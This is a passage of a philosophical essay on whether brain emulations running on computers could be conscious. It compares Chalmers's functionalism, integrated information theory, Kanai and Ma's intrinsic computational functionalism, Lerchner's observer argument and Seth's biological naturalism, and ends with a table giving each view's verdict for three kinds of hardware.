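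The test also depends on how the programmer writes the simulation. *CerebroSim*, for example, regenerates its synapses from a random seed instead of storing them. Its memory doesn't hold the strength of any one synapse, so an experimenter couldn't weaken that synapse by changing a stored number. Another program might store all the synapses and produce exactly the same spikes. If a mind depended on the roles of individual synapses, only the program that stored them might have the right organisation, even though both ran the same model.

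### Possibilities that never occur

On this account, having a mind depends partly on what a machine would do in circumstances that never arise. Suppose researchers record every number in an emulation while the emulated woman drinks a cup of coffee, then load them back into the same memory cells at the same moments. The cells go through the same states as before, but if someone changes one neuron's number, the numbers that follow are still those of the recording. By Chalmers's definition, the playback doesn't implement the emulation. Similarly, he says a videotape of his own life would not be a cognitive system.

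The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked this idea in 1989. Suppose somebody blocks a connection in a part of the machine that stays inactive while the woman drinks her coffee. The block would make a difference if the phone rang, but it doesn't ring. It is hard to believe the block could take away the taste of the coffee. Maudlin concluded that cognition is not based on computation. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument needed a fuller treatment than he gave it.

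Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, sides with the critics. He defends a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a program (the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one occasion). If unused possibilities make no difference to experience, only the trace matters, and the rock is again as good a candidate for having experience as the computer. Mitelut's conjecture that the cause of neural activity doesn't matter to experience also implies that unused possibilities don't matter.

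Maudlin's example is uncomfortable for functionalists, but dropping the requirement would be worse for them. Without it, they would have no principled way to distinguish a computer that responds to its circumstances from a rock whose states someone has labeled as steps in a computation.

Oron Shagrir objects that one physical system can implement several automata at once. If two of these were each sufficient for a different mind, the system would have two minds, which he thinks undermines the thesis that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Such cases would be strange, but they don't undermine premise 3, because the computer would still have the emulated woman's organisation, even if it had others too.

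### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a reason to reject the argument for emulation on ordinary computers, however detailed the emulation is. IIT is a theory of consciousness only, so it doesn't imply that a computer can't think or remember. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a paper from supporters of the theory, argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" and not of "doing".

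1. Experience has certain essential features, such as being unified. A physical system can be conscious only if its causal structure has corresponding features.
2. For any set of physical units, we can measure how much its present state determines about its own past and future states. This is the set's cause-effect power.
3. To find out how unified the set is, we cut the connections between its parts in every possible way and look for the cut that makes the least difference. The power lost in that cut is the set's integrated information, written Φ.
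4. Many sets of units overlap. Only the one with the most integrated information counts as conscious, and the theory calls it a complex. The same rule, known as exclusion, picks out a single scale of space and time.
5. The parts of a conventional computer connect in such a way that the computer probably forms no large complex. It breaks up into many small ones, whatever program it runs.

Two units that copy each other show how the third step works:

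x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t)

If we replace the signal from x to y with a coin toss, we can no longer predict the next state of y, so we lose one bit of information. Cutting the signal from y to x also loses one bit. Since every cut loses at least one bit, the pair is integrated. If x affected y but y had no effect on x, cutting the path from y to x would lose nothing, and the integrated information would be zero.

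An ordinary computer can simulate the pair with two memory cells, a and b, and a temporary store, r. The program has three steps:

r ← a,  then a ← b,  then b ← r

After the third step, a and b have swapped values, just as x and y do. But in the first step only a affects another cell, in the second only b does, and in the third only r does. At no step do two cells affect each other, so there is always a cut that loses nothing. The three cells together have no integrated information at any step, although they simulate an integrated system perfectly. (This version is simplified. It considers only effects, while IIT also considers causes, and it leaves out the circuit that selects each step.)

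Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply IIT's tools to a computer of this general kind. They compare pairs of systems made of units that are either on or off. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, and it simulates the other with full functional equivalence. According to IIT, the two systems still differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs.

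Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour without having our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". They are right to be cautious, because a real processor is far too large for anyone to analyse in full. Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch have been more definite. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which criticises their rejection of functionalism, they hold that even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not give the computer that brain's consciousness.

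If they are right, adding detail to the model won't help give it a mind. Simulating ion channels takes more memory cells and more steps, but it doesn't make the memory cells act on one another directly. Changing the hardware might help. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled that of a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. IIT therefore gives no special status to living cells.

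### Objections to the theory

Suppose engineers pause an emulation of a woman while she is halfway through a sentence, copy all its values from an ordinary computer to a machine with a separate circuit for each neuron, connected as the neurons are, and restart it. According to IIT, she might then begin to have experiences. But she would finish the sentence exactly as she would have on the old machine, and she would not report any loss if the engineers moved her back. As in the disputes about grain, asking her wouldn't settle whether she had experiences on either machine. Supporters of IIT can accept this, since they already think that what a system does is a poor guide to what it experiences.

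In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into a general objection known as the unfolding argument. For a limited period, a longer network without feedback can replace any network with feedback and give the same outputs. IIT implies that the original may be conscious and the replacement is not, yet the two would give identical answers in every experiment. Scientists who rely on people's reports could therefore never find evidence that favours the theory on this point. The argument is good, but it applies to more than IIT. A functionalist who denies that a giant table of stored responses has a mind must also accept that two systems can give the same reports and differ in experience.

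IIT also seems to imply that some systems are conscious when they are not. The two units that copy each other do nothing useful, but according to IIT they would have a tiny amount of consciousness if no larger complex included them. Many people find this harder to believe than the claim that a working emulation of a person is conscious. Supporters can fairly reply that we have no reliable intuitions about such simple systems, but this also weakens any appeal to the intuition that computers feel nothing.

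The rule of exclusion may be the weakest part of the case against emulation. If we treat the three steps of the swapping program as one long step, a and b affect each other just as x and y do. Under IIT, this slower description counts only if it has more integrated cause-effect power than every overlapping alternative. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) points out that without exclusion, an emulation could be conscious at its own coarse scale whatever was true of the transistors, though the paper doesn't claim that exclusion is false. It also questions why hardware elements should be the units, since a combination of several elements might describe the machine's own organisation better.

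### Intrinsic computational functionalism

In their June 2026 paper, Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on something intrinsic to a system, not on how an observer describes it. But they think this intrinsic property could be a computation. A system *intrinsically realises* a computation if it implements the computation and the states involved are the system's own. That means each state must affect what the system does and how it responds when someone interferes with it.

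They illustrate the idea with a system that has two on-off variables, x and y, and an on-off input, u:

x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 after that, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The pulse keeps circulating, so the system stores it.

Kanai and Ma then describe three devices that produce the same outputs. The first has two registers (small memory stores), one for x and one for y, and rewrites them at every step. The second is an unfolded circuit, which has separate gates for x and y at each step and uses each gate once. The third is a table of stored responses, like a tiny version of Block's workbook. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell the three apart, as long as the test has no more steps than the unfolded circuit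 can handle.

An experimenter who can manipulate their internal parts can easily tell them apart. If she holds y at 0 in the register machine, no pulse ever reaches the output. The unfolded circuit has no single y to hold. She can block the first pulse by holding the gate for y at time 1, but later pulses will still get through unless she also holds the later gates. The table may have nothing that corresponds to y. Only the register machine has the original's internal organisation.

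The main theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. If conscious properties depend only on organisation of this kind, then two systems with the same organisation have the same conscious properties. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the proof has no hidden content and that the theorem doesn't show that consciousness is computational. The theorem is useful because it makes premise 3 precise. Someone who denies that an emulation is conscious has to name the structure it lacks, rather than just point out that it's a simulation.

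Exact sameness is too much to ask of a brain model, so they add an approximate version:

difference in experience < L × ε

Here ε is the limit on how far the organisations of the two systems differ, and L is how sensitive experience is to such differences. A small L would mean that an emulation can be slightly wrong without changing what the person feels. But nobody knows how large L is, or even how to measure the distance between two experiences, so modellers can't yet use the formula to work out how accurate an emulation must be.

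Kanai and Ma also answer Maudlin by arguing that idle machinery doesn't count, because the relevant possibilities depend on parts that are active in producing the present state. The register for y counts, since the machine reads and rewrites it at every step, but a disconnected backup doesn't. This deals well with backups, but a brain is a harder case because many of its neurons are silent at any moment. They would probably have to say that a silent neuron still contributes, since its neighbours would behave differently if it fired. Blocking a connection from such a neuron might then matter, which is what Maudlin found incredible.

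Kanai and Ma don't say whether an ordinary computer running a brain emulation would pass their test. There is some reason to think it would, because their register machine could use ordinary memory cells, and a program that keeps each neuron's voltage in one cell and rewrites it every round looks much like that machine. But real computers often move data, so the number for a neuron may be in main memory at one moment and in a faster memory beside the processor the next. The variable in the program then persists, but no particular piece of hardware holds it throughout. Kanai and Ma have no rule yet for choosing the right scale of description, so they can't say whether such a variable would count.

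### Lerchner's observer

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026) that a machine can't have a computation of its own, because computation is a description that depends on an observer. Physical processes are continuous, so the voltage in a memory cell can take any value within a range. Someone has to divide that range into a finite set of meaningful states, such as 0 and 1, before what the cell does counts as computation. Lerchner calls whoever does this the mapmaker, and says it must be an agent that already has experiences. If he is right, computation presupposes experience and so can't produce it.

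If Lerchner is right, no level of detail is sufficient. A model of every molecule contains more symbols than a model of every neuron, but those symbols still need a mapmaker to assign them meaning. Lerchner therefore distinguishes simulation, which reproduces behaviour through the physical properties of the symbols, from instantiation, which depends on what the system physically is.

He anticipates two criticisms. Some people think we can't assess machine consciousness without a complete theory of consciousness, but he replies that we need only a correct account of computation. Others may suspect him of favouring living tissue, but he replies that an artificial system could in principle be conscious, though only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

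The claim that an observer has to divide up the voltages is doubtful. Engineers design memory cells so that intermediate voltages quickly move to one of two stable values, and a cell does this whether or not anyone is there to read it. People choose which voltage to call 1 and whether it stands for a spike in a brain, but these choices don't change how many stable states the cell has. Kanai and Ma require this kind of state, one that the system's own behaviour determines and that stays the same under any relabelling.

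Lerchner could reply that a stable voltage is still not a *meaningful* state. That's true, but the spikes in a brain aren't labeled with meanings either, and a person can taste coffee without anyone outside interpreting her spikes. If something about a brain's physical makeup gives its activity meaning, Lerchner needs to identify it and show that no computer has it. Otherwise, the argument shows only that programs on paper aren't conscious, which functionalists accept.

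John Searle had earlier made a similar objection to IIT. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), he argued that information depends on an observer and consciousness doesn't. Koch and Tononi replied that they measure differences that affect the system itself, whether or not anyone observes it. The reply is convincing, and functionalists who define computation by causes and effects can use it too.

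### Seth and living systems

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness "is a property of only, but not necessarily all, living systems". If he is right, an emulation would be conscious only if the machine running it were alive, and no program can make a machine alive.

Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows that people use the name "biological naturalism" for several different views. One version is only the claim that the laws of nature make some biological property necessary for consciousness. That property might be metabolism or the electrical influence of neurons on their neighbours, and a machine could perhaps have either without being alive. Other versions may amount to very fine-grained functionalism, in which case a more detailed model could satisfy them. De Weerd finds that biological naturalists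 have said little about why any particular property should be necessary, and that their dispute with functionalists appears to be at a stalemate. Godfrey-Smith's demand for physical brain rhythms is more specific than most such proposals, so it is easier to build a machine that meets it.

### One emulation on three kinds of hardware

Suppose researchers had an ideal model of a woman's brain. They could run it on an ordinary processor, or build neuromorphic (brain-like) hardware for it, with one physical unit for each neuron and direct connections between the units. Or they could make a living, atom-for-atom copy of her brain, without software. The table shows whether each system would have experiences like hers.

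| View | Ordinary processor | One physical unit per neuron | Physical copy | Could a finer program change the verdict on the processor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, if the model is fine enough | Yes, if the units are accurate enough | Yes | Yes, up to the right grain |
| Integrated information theory | No | Yes, if the units affect one another as neurons do | Yes | No |
| Kanai and Ma | Undecided | More likely | Yes | Yes, if the machine really has the added structure |
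| Lerchner | No | Only if its physical constitution is right | Presumably | No |
| Seth | No | No, unless it is alive | Yes | No |

(The verdicts for Kanai and Ma assume that consciousness depends on computational organisation, which they do not claim to have shown.)

For Chalmers, a program that uses point neurons could fail to have a mind, while one that also tracks ion channels could have one on the same computer. He and supporters of IIT might both say that today's simulated fly has no experience, he because the model is too coarse and they because the graphics processor has the wrong causal structure. If IIT is right, adding hunger, learning and ten thousand compartments per neuron to the simulation would make no difference.

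Detail matters again for IIT once the researchers build special hardware, but the detail has to be in the circuits. A chip could have one unit for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. If the fly's experience depends on how the branches of its neurons affect one another, the chip also needs separate physical parts for the branches. Calculating the branches' voltages one after another inside each unit would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. Sending every spike through one shared channel would also recreate it, even if the chip had the right number of units. The description "brain-like" is therefore too vague to settle the question, and engineers would have to examine how each chip works.

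The choice of view also affects what a laboratory should do. Researchers who want to create a conscious fly should spend their money on measuring neurons if they accept Chalmers's view, or on computer circuits if they accept IIT. To researchers who want to avoid creating an animal that suffers, an ordinary processor would seem safe under IIT, however detailed the model becomes. Relying on this is risky, because on Chalmers's view each improvement to the model makes suffering more likely.
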